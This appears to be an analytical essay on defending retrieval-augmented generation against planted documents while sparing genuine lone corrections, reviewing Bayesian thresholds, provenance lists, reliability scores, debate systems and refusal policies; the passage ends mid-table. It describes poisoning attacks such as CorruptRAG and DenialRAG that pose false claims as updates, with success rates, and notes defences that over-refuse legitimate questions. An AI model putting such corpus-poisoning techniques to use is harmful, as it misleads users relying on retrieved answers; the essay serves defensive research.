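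A single strict filter wouldn't suit all medical advice, because the two medical rows differ more than medicine and news do. A false dose could kill someone, while a patient who misses a true change in the dose usually loses little. With a safety warning, both mistakes are serious, because patients may stop a drug they need if the warning is false, or keep taking a harmful drug if the filter drops a true warning. L_g is also high in news search, because people use it to find what older pages don't contain. But news doesn't have a single threshold either, since L_p would be much larger for a false report that names an innocent person as a murderer than for a false report about a bridge.

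Defenders argue from redundancy that L_g is small for a document that repeats the others, but a lone dissenter is the only document in the retrieved set making its claim. Even ordinary answers have few supporting passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted the truly relevant passages among the top five for 50 queries from Natural Questions. Most queries had fewer than three, and only a few had four.

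### How likely is it that a lone dissenter is planted?

Let b be the share of all lone dissenting documents that are planted. Bayes' rule then gives the chance p for a particular document:

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × R,

where R is how common the document's features are among planted documents, divided by how common they are among genuine ones. If planted and genuine documents look the same, R is 1 and p equals b. Reading the document more closely can't change that, so the operator needs to know b.

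Cattan and colleagues' experts found 62 queries on which sources disagreed because some were out of date, and 5 on which a source was wrong. So among conflicts over a fact with one correct answer, about 7% involved a false source, which is below the 10% threshold in the worked example. This figure is too rough for an operator to rely on. Cattan and colleagues chose many of the queries because their answers change over time, and they warn that the mix doesn't represent ordinary searches. They also suggest that genuine misinformation is rare in the top ten results because search engines demote it. Some of the five false sources may be honest mistakes.

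Tests of poison filters usually plant at least one document for every attacked question. Nearly every document that contradicts a correct majority is therefore planted, and removing it nearly always looks right. A filter tuned on such tests would be too strict for a system that attackers seldom target.

A good objection to treating b as fixed is that attackers respond to filters. If a system is known to keep lone dissenting documents, planting them becomes more worthwhile and b rises. An operator who measured b at 5% and switched the filter off might find it at 15% a few months later. The removal rule still holds, but the operator has to keep measuring b, and do so separately for different subjects, since far more people would gain from planting a product recommendation than a false date for the sailing of the Titanic.

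### Planted documents that pose as updates

Three recent attacks show this symmetry in practice by presenting a false claim as an update or correction. CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, plants one document per question that describes the correct answer as outdated. ToxicRAG, by Lu and colleagues, adds an explanation of what supposedly changed. *DenialRAG* describes an attack that rejects the correct answer as a misconception. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* used the same disguise for false amendments to building rules. Genuine corrections also describe earlier answers as outdated, explain what changed and reject misconceptions.

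Disguising a false answer as an update seems to work. On Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues compared their false update with a single planted passage that only asserts the wrong answer. The plain passage succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the answering model, and the false update on 86% to 91%. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because the attacks may have used different samples of questions and the documents differed in length. All four answering models were also small.

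*DenialRAG* includes results for larger models, averaged over three sets of questions. The DenialRAG attack's success rate fell from 83.5% on four cheaper models to 53.2% on four stronger ones, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. The paper's explanation is that a model can reject a flat contradiction if it knows the correct answer, but to reject a claimed update it must also work out whether the document contains newer information. This is plausible but not proven, since the success rate of a passage that merely asserted the wrong answer also fell by only 11.9 points. The clearest support comes from GPT-5.5, on which CorruptRAG succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions and DenialRAG on 31% to 44%.

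Knowledge checks stopped many of the false updates. With GPT-5.2, AstuteRAG cut CorruptRAG's success rates from 80–91% to 4–8%. With GPT-5-mini, the same defence left them at 52–77%. But the tests kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, and the standard answers had not changed, so every claimed update was false. A model that rejected all updates without reading them would have scored perfectly, so the results for GPT-5.2 don't show that it can recognise a true update.

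A filter that is stricter about updates is also stricter about genuine ones, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose 8% of lone dissenting documents are planted, and the filter uses phrases such as "this replaces earlier guidance" as evidence.

- At first the phrase appears in half of the genuine corrections and a tenth of the planted documents, so R is 1/5. A genuine amendment that contains it has a p of about 1.7%, and a filter with a 10% threshold keeps it.
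- Attackers then start putting the phrase in every planted document, and R rises to 2. The same amendment now has a p of about 15%, and the filter removes it.

Readers need a regulator's amendment to say which rule it replaces, but attackers can copy that wording to make a planted document look like a correction. Once they do, a filter that treats the wording as suspicious will also penalise the genuine documents that use it. Genuine documents without such wording can be suspected too. In a test in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a model wrongly judged nearly half of the genuine news passages to be fabricated.

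### Ways to tell the two documents apart

The symmetry argument is valid, but it applies only to filters that read nothing except the retrieved text, and only to documents whose texts give no useful clue. Often the text does give one. For example, one query in the collection by Cattan and colleagues was about the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. One page gave the date as 30 May 2017. Another gave the premiere as 4 April and the finale as 30 May, so a careful reader can see where the wrong date came from. Such clues probably help more with honest mistakes than with forgeries, because forgers can take care to leave none.

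Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested how well models spot a false source. They took 96 queries on which the search results agreed and rewrote one result in each set to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the original ones. But the original sets contained no dissenting document, so a model could do well just by detecting that one source disagreed. The test would also have needed sets in which the lone dissenter was right to challenge the symmetry argument.

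**Dates** are another possible clue. A recent date on the fifth document is weak evidence, because a planted document is usually recent too. The dates of the other four are more useful. If they appeared after the supposed change and still give 80 centimetres, the fifth is probably false. If all four are older than the change, their agreement is no evidence about the new rule. Current models may not reason this way. Khatri and colleagues gave the same search results to 11 decision models, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Removing every publication date, or adding a ranking by recency, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of 22 tests. The models seemed to recognise outdated pages by conflicting values and by wording such as "former" or "as of", which an attacker can imitate. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)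 describes a benchmark that makes this shortcut harder by barring labels such as "archived" or "outdated" from superseded documents.

Advocates of provenance rely on origin to tell the two apart. If the regulator signs its amendments cryptographically, the system can confirm that the fifth document is real without judging what it claims. But a missing signature doesn't show that a document is fake, because many genuine documents have none. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about provenance in general, that it can raise confidence in verified content but can't label everything that is unverified. The operator still has to estimate p for an unsigned page. Origin labels don't automatically help much either. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AstuteRAG gained 2.1 points of accuracy on Natural Questions by tracking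 where each claim came from, but lost 0.7 on TriviaQA. These labels mainly separate retrieved passages from the model's own memory, so the results are weak evidence about whether knowing the publisher helps.

The best defence of majority rule is that later corroboration can distinguish a correct outlier from a planted document. If the regulator really raised the minimum width, trade magazines and builders' websites will soon repeat the new figure, and a consensus filter that drops the amendment today will accept it once enough of them do. A planted claim stays uncorroborated unless the attacker plants more documents. However, a user who asks today still gets the old width, and on a subject that few people write about, the corroboration may never come.

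**A second source** can settle the question at once. The system could look up the rule on the regulator's own website, but it can take a vote or compare embeddings without doing so. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a similar failure among AI agents playing medical specialists. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The system went with the majority, although it could have checked the scan again.

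Those who would keep disputed documents also rely on a second source, but they leave the checking to the reader. They add a third action to the two that the removal rule allows, which is to keep the document and warn the reader that the sources conflict. Suppose the warning reduces the loss from a planted document from 9 to 2, but adds a loss of 0.3 when the document is genuine, because some readers will wrongly distrust it. When p is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 if the document is removed or kept without a warning, and 0.47 if it is kept with one. With these numbers, the warning is the best choice whenever p is between about 4% and 26%. If readers ignore the warning, however, a planted document does as much harm as it would without one.

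## The case for judging where a document comes from

A forger can copy the wording of an amendment more easily than the regulator's website or signature, so advocates of provenance filters look at where a document comes from. In terms of Bayes' rule, they want a feature whose likelihood ratio, R, is far from 1.

Suppose again that 8% of lone dissenting documents are planted and a filter removes any document with a p above 10%. Both ratios are invented.

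- Arriving through the regulator's verified channel is 100 times as common among genuine dissenters as among planted ones. A document from that channel has a p of about 0.1%, and the filter keeps it however many others it contradicts.
- Coming from an unknown website is three times as common among planted dissenters as among genuine ones. A document from such a site has a p of about 21%, and the filter removes it.

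A filter that judges documents by their origin can therefore keep the fire-exit amendment, which every voting rule would discard. But it is also more likely to discard true documents from unfamiliar sources.

### Registered documents, approved publishers and reliability scores

The strictest provenance filter accepts only registered documents, each identified by its hash. Changing one character changes the hash, so the filter catches even small edits that a reader would miss. Judging content works badly against such edits. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the knowledge check that caught nearly every invented article removed only 35% of real articles in which someone had altered a single fact.

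A matching hash proves only that the document is the one the operator registered. Someone still has to check the document before it is registered, and the operator has to control the whole collection.

An allowlist approves publishers instead of individual documents, so it can admit an article published a minute ago. The operator has to choose the publishers and verify that each page comes from the publisher it names. The forecasting system described earlier did not verify this, so its allowlist gave no protection against articles that falsely carried an approved name.

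Reliability scores are more gradual. The system gives each source a score and uses it to rank documents or weight their votes, so a doubtful source loses influence without being excluded. The operator needs a way to set the scores and keep them current.

### Eight defences for a building-regulations assistant

Yingyan He's November 2026 thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, tests a registered list in detail. It uses LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves passages and builds a graph of the collection. During indexing, a language model picks out entities, such as escape stairs, and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. The passages and descriptions both go into the prompt.

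The collection contained an official manual and the British government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations. Yingyan He wrote 150 questions about them, 93 of which concerned life safety. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, an attack on the text succeeded on 33 questions and an attack on the graph succeeded on 22.

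The defence had three layers, which the thesis tested in all eight combinations.

- The provenance layer ranks passages by similarity to the question, plus a trust score, minus an outlier score. A passage from a registered document with a matching hash gets a trust score of 2, and a passage that the system can't trace to the list gets −1.
- The graph layer compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values and deletes relations that contradict them.
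- The generation layer checks each sentence of the finished answer against the evidence it cites. If it can't confirm a sentence, it withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original text.

The test used the graph attack, with passages planted for 72 questions and none for the other 78. The system answered every question three times. All figures are percentages, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

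| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 42 | 90 |
| Provenance | 2 | 0 | 86 | 92 |
| Graph | 17 | 0 | 45 | 87 |
| Generation | 5 | 72 | 5 | 15 |
| Provenance and graph | 2 | 1 | 84 | 91 |
| Provenance and generation | 0 | 77 | 19 | 32 |
| Graph and generation | 5 | 69 | 7 | 18 |
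| All three | 0 | 80 | 17 | 23 |

The provenance layer raised the share of attacked questions that the system answered correctly from 42% to 86%, without refusing any. The graph layer made almost no difference, partly because the planted passages disputed where a rule applied without changing the official number.

The full defence refused four of every five attacked questions, and its accuracy on the others fell from 90% to 23%, though it looks perfect if judged by attack success rate alone. All four combinations that included the generation layer lost between 58 and 74 points of accuracy on those other questions. The layer never found a contradiction, and it withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. LightRAG cites whole files, so the layer was comparing each sentence with many unrelated passages. A citation check with more exact references might do much better.

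The provenance layer didn't detect falsehoods either. In one defended run, about 55 planted passages per question were still among the candidates, but none were among the 2,876 passages that reached the model. The planted passages ranked too low because their documents weren't on the list.

Yingyan He also ran this layer on a collection with no planted documents. Clean accuracy stayed the same in the version used above, although the data were consistent with a loss of up to 4.6 points. Accuracy fell by 32 points in another version, which differed only in the outlier score, which penalises a passage that one search method finds and another misses. Since every document was registered and had the same trust score, the outlier score must have caused the loss. Advocates of provenance can fairly cite this result as evidence against outlier filters.

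### A genuine amendment that was not on the list

A registered list can't remove genuine documents if they are all registered, so those results provide little evidence about correct outliers. Yingyan He therefore added a genuine 2026 amendment to Approved Document B, which covers fire safety, and wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on it. With the provenance layer running, the system answered each question three times in each of three set-ups and was scored on the majority answer.

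- Without the amendment, it answered 3 of the 20 questions correctly.
- With the amendment in the collection but not on the list, it answered 17 correctly.
- With the amendment on the list, it answered 16 correctly.

The filter withheld the amendment's passages, but their content still reached the model through the graph descriptions. This may be why leaving the amendment off the list made a difference of only one question, 17 versus 16.

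Yingyan He captured the prompts three times for each of the 16 questions on which the amendment had distinctive wording. When the amendment was unregistered, its wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions and in none of the retrieved passages. LightRAG merges material from several documents into these descriptions and doesn't record where each part came from, so the provenance layer had no origin to check.

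If the filter had also covered the descriptions, the system would probably have scored close to the 3 out of 20 it got without the amendment. The true loss from a leak-proof list would then be about 13 or 14 of the 20 questions, until somebody registered the amendment. The leak also helped the attacker. When the provenance layer ran alone, the attack still succeeded in five answers, none of which cited a planted passage. For two questions where the attack still succeeded in a later run, the captured prompts contained the false claim in the graph descriptions every time.

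The thesis recommends verifying who submitted each document before indexing it, and keeping a log. This keeps both forgeries and unregistered amendments out of the index.

A separate test shows why an operator might accept that. Yingyan He planted three fabricated notices of amendments from 2026:

- one cut the maximum travel distance to an exit in a small block of flats from 4.5 to 3.5 metres;
- one raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 to 900 millimetres;
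- one lowered the guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres.

The system answered each question three times on each of two collections. All 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule. The scoring still marked many of them correct because they also mentioned the true value, describing it as the old rule.

Registration doesn't settle which official document applies, however. In two larger collections with nothing planted, Yingyan He asked five questions about amendments that had not yet come into force. On each collection, the system presented one amendment as current law. The list therefore needs to record each rule's effective date, and the system has to use that date when it answers.

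### Learning which sources are reliable

Outside a closed collection, an operator may have to settle for scoring sources. The simplest approach gives each type of source a fixed score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a number for its source type. Government pages get 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and unknown sources 0.35. A page from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.90 therefore scores 0.315 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.36, which scores 0.324.

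A test of this approach used 120 health documents, ten of them misleading. The average share of misleading documents in the top five results fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. Ten questions are too few to establish much. The misleading documents also carried honest labels such as "AI-generated", and documents with falsely upgraded labels were harder to keep out.

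Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, try to learn the reliability scores instead. Their system, RA-RAG, retrieves from each source separately to get one answer per source. It then estimates each source's reliability from a set of check questions.

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system takes a weighted vote on each check question.
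3. It scores each source by the share of its answers that match the winning answers, ignoring questions on which the source has no answer.
4. It turns the scores into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle. With N sources, a score of w becomes a weight of N × w − 1.

For a user's question, the system consults the four most reliable sources that have something relevant and takes a weighted vote among them.

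Weighting votes by each source's estimated reliability can save a correct outlier. One question asked when season eight of the television series *Shameless* would start. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would pick 2018. But the two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of about 1.5, while the correct source had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of about 4.3, so its answer won.

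But the record that saved this source came from agreeing with the others on earlier questions, so the method still relies on majority rule, only at an earlier stage. Suppose a specialist newsletter answers ten check questions correctly, but on four of them every other source gives an outdated answer. RA-RAG scores the newsletter at 60% and the others at up to 100%. A source that is often first with a true correction would look unreliable. Check questions with independently verified answers would prevent this, but someone would have to verify them, and Hwang and colleagues designed the method to save that labour.

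Hwang and colleagues also tested their reliability estimates on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts from an X account that shares breaking news. The system judged 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the posts, and it estimated the account's reliability at 0.66 when the true figure was 0.74. They attribute the lower accuracy on the posts to the shortage of other coverage of recent events, and expect specialised subjects to be difficult for the same reason.

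### Sources without a record

A new website has no history to score, and some methods give it little chance to build one. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) adjusts each source's score according to user feedback on the answers it contributed to. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also updated their scores after each question, in a simulation where the feedback was always right. Scores rose for government pages and journals, but blogs and unknown sources never reached the top five, so they got no feedback and their scores never changed. A source that starts with a low score can therefore be stuck with it, however good its documents are.

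Asking a language model what it knows about a publisher doesn't solve this. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had GPT-5.5 rate 60 websites, half of them new and half well known, as low, medium or high in credibility. Its ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sites, for 56% of the sites. They also cite an audit by Yang and Menczer in which larger models tended to refuse to rate lesser-known sources, while smaller ones made more mistakes.

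Models can also label too many middling outlets unreliable. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 correctly classified more than 90% of the outlets with high or low credibility, but labeled 75% and 66% of the medium ones unreliable, respectively. An operator who removes everything a model labels unreliable would lose most of that middle group.

Rating a site by its articles works better than rating it by its name. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that rates sites without using their names. It checks each article for false claims, propaganda, bias and misleading headlines, and gives recent articles more weight. On the same 60 websites, it was right 92% of the time. The best reply to the complaint about new sources is therefore that a site can earn a rating quickly. But in the main test, every error concerned a site with fewer than eight articles.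 One site had five articles, and a mistake about the newest, which carried 71% of the weight, was enough to change the site's rating.

This reply works less well for a site that specialises in correct outliers. The system checks articles against Google search results, and its "mixed" category includes claims it can't verify as well as inaccurate ones. A small site that is the first to report true events could get a worse rating because nobody else has confirmed its reports yet. Links between websites, another signal studied in *CrediBench* (2025), don't help much either when few other sites link to it.

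Established outlets tend to get more trust than they deserve. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that non-expert raters judged about 95% of mainstream news outlets trustworthy, whereas journalism experts judged 30% of them not credible. An allowlist of familiar names would repeat the non-experts' mistake. There is also no undisputed set of ratings to copy. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and Eldifrawi and colleagues relied on the same ratings for their 92%.

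Operators can reduce this bias by approving sources subject by subject. For building rules, the regulator and a few specialist publishers matter more than famous newspapers. This approach requires expertise in every subject the system covers, which is feasible for a building-regulations assistant but much harder for a general search engine.

### False documents from trusted sources

A source's good record doesn't guarantee that its next document will be reliable. Hwang and colleagues mention hacked accounts, which could spread many false claims before the next score update.

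Paid publication is a more ordinary route. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough*, commercial news searches return paid press releases and syndicated articles alongside reports from major publishers, and anyone can publish through these channels. Fabricated press releases have moved share prices. An allowlist that approves every page on a newspaper's website may also approve press releases that the newspaper republishes automatically. An operator can limit approval to pages written by the newspaper's own staff if the search results show which pages those are.

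A system that detects weak sourcing also needs a rule for acting on it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested a forecasting system in which a supervisor reviews forecasts from ten agents. In 29% of runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor noted that the event appeared in only a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. It could replace the agents' average forecast only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

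Labelling a document as less credible is a weaker measure than removing it. Yingyan He cites an experiment in which credibility labels cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. The labelled documents were still part of the model's input and often affected its answers.

### The wait for registration

A registered list also delays every genuine document until somebody approves it. If a regulator publishes an amendment on Monday and the operator registers it on Thursday, users get the old rule for three days.

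The wait for registration may not matter much for regulations, because amendments are often published before they take effect. When Yingyan He tested the larger collections on 12 September 2026, they already contained amendments that would take effect 18 days later. An operator who follows the regulator's announcements could have registered them before then. Automatically registering documents that carry the regulator's signature would shorten the wait further, but it would also admit anything signed with a stolen key.

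News comes without such notice. Someone asking whether a bridge is open needs the report that it closed an hour ago, which a registered list won't contain. An allowlist can admit the report immediately if it comes from an approved newspaper, but if only a small local site has covered the closure, the user has to wait until an approved publisher repeats it.

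## The case for keeping disputed documents and reporting the disagreement

When only one small local site reports that a bridge has closed, the system can pass on the report and note that no other source has confirmed it, rather than trusting the site or ignoring it. Some researchers would handle most conflicts between documents this way. If a filter deletes the fire-exit amendment, the user gets no sign that anything is missing. An answer that gives both widths, with their dates and publishers, gives a builder reason to ring the regulator before cutting the doorway.

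Deletion also assumes that one of the conflicting documents is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963 and another 1956, and both are right, because one is about the basketball player and the other is about a professor with the same name.

Some designs set rules for each kind of conflict. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents differing opinions side by side with their sources. If the documents come from different periods, it favours the latest and mentions the change. This is risky if the latest is a forgery, like the amendments that Yingyan He fabricated. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives the answering model stricter instructions. The model can't base an answer solely on a document suspected of being planted, but it may mention the document to explain a conflict.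 If the system can't resolve a conflict, the model must give the competing values, and a program rejects answers that silently pick one.

### One agent per document

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a test set in which a system has to keep some conflicting documents and ignore others. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question has one to three correct answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two documents in which a false answer replaces the correct one, and up to two that are irrelevant or low-quality. On average, a question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer. A response counts as correct only if it gives every correct answer and no false one.

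Their own system, MADAM-RAG, stages a debate.

1. Each document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. The agents read this summary and keep or revise their own answers.
4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator then writes the final response.

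A lone document therefore has its own agent, however many other documents disagree with it. In the Michael Jordan example, the agents whose documents give 1963 and 1956 both keep their answers once the summary shows that the dates belong to different people. A third agent has an altered document that gives 1998 for the basketball player. That agent can't support the date, and the aggregator leaves 1998 out.

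The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions that each method answered correctly. AstuteRAG, the knowledge check described earlier, groups documents that agree and answers from the most reliable group.

| Model | All documents in one prompt | AstuteRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

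The debate gained only two to six points over a single prompt, and the best score was barely a third. It gained more on simpler tests, with 4 to 11.5 points on questions that had several correct answers and no false documents, and 16 to 19 points on questions that had one correct answer and some altered documents. AstuteRAG's results with GPT-4o-mini support the case against deletion. Choosing one group of documents cut the RAMDocs score from 25% to 13%, and the score on the test with several correct answers from 51.5% to 15%.

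Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when one correct answer has more support than another. They took 200 questions with two correct answers, kept one document for the first answer, and increased the number for the second from one to three. Although all the documents were true and relevant, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less. These results show that a rare document can lose its influence even when no filter removes it.

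False documents lowered accuracy more. For another 200 questions, each with two correct answers supported by one document apiece, Wang and colleagues added up to three documents that all gave the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and AstuteRAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed higher than theirs.

The aggregator made the responses more precise but slightly more likely to omit a correct answer, a trade-off that filter designers also face. Wang and colleagues accept it because they think including a false answer can do more harm than missing a true one.

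A debate also depends on each agent reading its own document correctly. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The adapted method beat single prompts on documents written from templates, but did worse than single prompts on versions rewritten in more natural language.

### Deleting fewer documents

Other designers still delete documents but try to spare the useful ones. In *SeCon-RAG* (2025), Si, Zhu and colleagues combine two filters and remove a document only if both flag it. One filter, based on the same idea as CleanBase, flags documents whose embeddings are very close to the centre of a cluster. The other has a language model list a document's entities, purpose and relations, and compares them with those of ten documents that people have checked.

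Suppose two filters each catch 90% of planted documents and wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones, and their errors are independent. If a document is removed only when both filters flag it, they remove 1% of genuine documents but catch only 81% of planted ones.

Si and colleagues compared their system with TrustRAG, using five language models on three test sets. With no poisoned documents planted, their system was more accurate in 14 of the 15 combinations, and its average advantage across all 15 was 5.6 points. At a 20% poisoning rate, its attack success rate was never higher than TrustRAG's. At a 100% rate, it was sometimes higher. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, attacks succeeded 10.9% of the time against their system and 3.0% against TrustRAG.

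These scores don't show how many useful documents the system kept. On Natural Questions with Mistral-12B and no planted documents, it scored 82%, while TrustRAG scored 73% and a system with no filter scored 68%. The unfiltered system discarded no documents, so keeping more of them can't explain a score above 68%.

Much of the gain may come from a later stage, in which the model compares each retrieved document with the question, the other documents and its own knowledge, and discards any that conflict. This stage can therefore discard an amendment that passed the paired filters. It also provides most of the protection. On HotpotQA with Mistral-12B at a 100% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the full system, 25% without the paired filters, and 56% without the later stage.

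### Choosing documents for the viewpoints they add

A prompt has limited room, so a system that deletes nothing still has to choose which documents to include. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, built a ranker called LMVU that adds documents one at a time, looking for viewpoints the prompt doesn't yet contain. If S is the set already chosen and V lists the viewpoints in a document or set, the value of a new document e is

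ΔV(e | S) = |V(e) \ V(S)|,

the number of viewpoints in e that S lacks. In the fire-exit example, once the prompt contains one page that gives 80 centimetres, a second such page adds nothing and the amendment adds one. In use, LMVU has no viewpoint labels, so it predicts this value from 18 features, such as a document's relevance to the question and its similarity to those already chosen.

With room for 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, LMVU covered all the viewpoints in questions from the World Values Survey, while a standard method that balances relevance against repetition covered 92%. LMVU also covered more viewpoints on the European Social Survey (89% versus 84%) and on Perspectrum, a set of claims with arguments for and against (95% versus 93%). The samples were small, with only six questions from the World Values Survey, and the confidence intervals for all three gains include zero.

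Most of these questions concern opinions, where each view deserves a place. A planted falsehood also adds a viewpoint, so LMVU would probably choose it over another page with the correct figure. Duan and colleagues planted no documents and didn't test the final answers. Their second measure gives a viewpoint half credit for one source and full credit for two, so a second page giving 80 centimetres adds as much credit as the first page giving 90. Using this measure would weaken the preference for lone documents, true or false.

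### Answering only from cross-checked claims

If a disputed document stays in the prompt, the model may treat it as true. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues prompted a model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know". These instructions cut the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the planted claim.

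Their system, Cordon-MAS, therefore never shows the documents to the model that writes the answer.

- An extractor reads the documents and reduces each claim to a short record, such as "coltsfoot, supports, sleep", without the persuasive wording around it.
- An auditor gives each claim a risk score, R = I × (1 − S). S is the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with it, and I measures how much the answer changes if the claim is removed. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65.
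- A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
- A writer answers from the approved claims, or the system refuses.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five collections with 50 questions each. The mean attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% for a system with no defence and 14.3% for RobustRAG. With no poisoned documents planted, however, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions. The share was lowest on HotpotQA, at 40%, because the extractor reads each document separately and can't connect facts from several.

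These refusals withhold some correct answers. With no poisoned documents planted, Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. Yu and colleagues reply that the undefended system got the other 47% wrong without warning, while Cordon-MAS got about 11% wrong and refused 40%.

Let w be the loss from a wrong answer and r the loss from a refusal. The average loss per question is 0.47w for the undefended system and 0.11w + 0.40r for Cordon-MAS. Cordon-MAS therefore does better whenever w is more than about 1.1 times r, even with no attackers. A wrong fire-exit width probably does far more harm than a refusal that sends the builder to the regulator, so the measurements support this reply fairly well. The support would be weaker for an undefended system that made fewer mistakes.

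Cordon-MAS doesn't do much for correct outliers, though, because its auditor filters claims by consensus. If the amendment is the only document that gives 90 centimetres, S is 0. If removing it would change the answer a lot, so that I is 0.9, its risk score is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. The gate then receives no information about the conflict.

Like a consensus filter, it is also weak against planted documents that support one another, which got past the auditor 70.3% of the time. When Yu and colleagues planted five documents posing as corrections for each question on SciFact, the attack succeeded 26% of the time, even with an added knowledge check. The low average isn't entirely stable either. On SciFact, the standard attack succeeded 2% of the time in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

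### Refusing whenever sources disagree

A simpler policy is to refuse to answer whenever the documents disagree. The CATS benchmark, introduced in *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), is a good test of this policy. Its 736 questions come with retrieved documents and labels showing how the documents relate and whether they contain enough evidence for an answer.

| How the documents relate | Should answer | Should refuse |
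|---|---|---|
| They agree or complement one another | 330 | 102 |
| They report conflicting opinions or findings | 96 | 13 |
| Some are outdated | 145 | 13 |
| Some contain misinformation | 37 | 0 |

In 304 cases the documents disagree, and only 26 of those call for a refusal. Most of the cases that call for a refusal involve no disagreement, because the documents don't contain the answer. A system that refused whenever documents disagreed and answered otherwise would make the right choice on 48% of the questions, compared with 83% for a system that always answered. Mishra and colleagues chose the mix of cases to cover every type of conflict, so these shares don't describe ordinary searches, but they do show that disagreement is a poor sign that evidence is missing.

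Models can learn to decide better when to answer and when to refuse. Mishra and colleagues trained four models to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering or refusing. The trained models refused 90% to 100% of the questions they should have refused. Untrained models refused 0% to 63% of them, depending on the model and prompt. The trained models also refused 1% to 12% of the questions they should have answered. However, the refusal examples in the training data and the benchmark came from the same earlier dataset, so the models may have partly learned to recognise its style. Training also didn't consistently help the models answer correctly.

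A system can also treat disagreement as one reason for doubt among several. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) counts unresolved conflict towards the system's uncertainty instead of averaging it away. In tests on medical questions in *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a score that took conflict into account was better than the model's confidence alone at identifying questions that were safe to answer. Confidence is unreliable here, since swapping the order of a correct and a contradictory document changed both the answers and the confidence.

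### A hearing for planted claims

The most serious objection to reporting disagreement is that the answer repeats attackers' false claims and names a source for them, whereas a filter would have deleted them. If a claim accuses an innocent person of murder, repeating it does harm even if the answer labels it as disputed. Mentioning a false fire-exit width does much less harm, because the reader can check it.

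In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four ways of reading disputed documents, using the same language model and 921 questions from Natural Questions. Korn attacked each with CorruptRAG's false updates. The attack success rates below cover only questions that each system answered correctly with nothing planted.

| System | Correct with nothing planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
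| Ten passages in one prompt | 92.0% | 81.9% |
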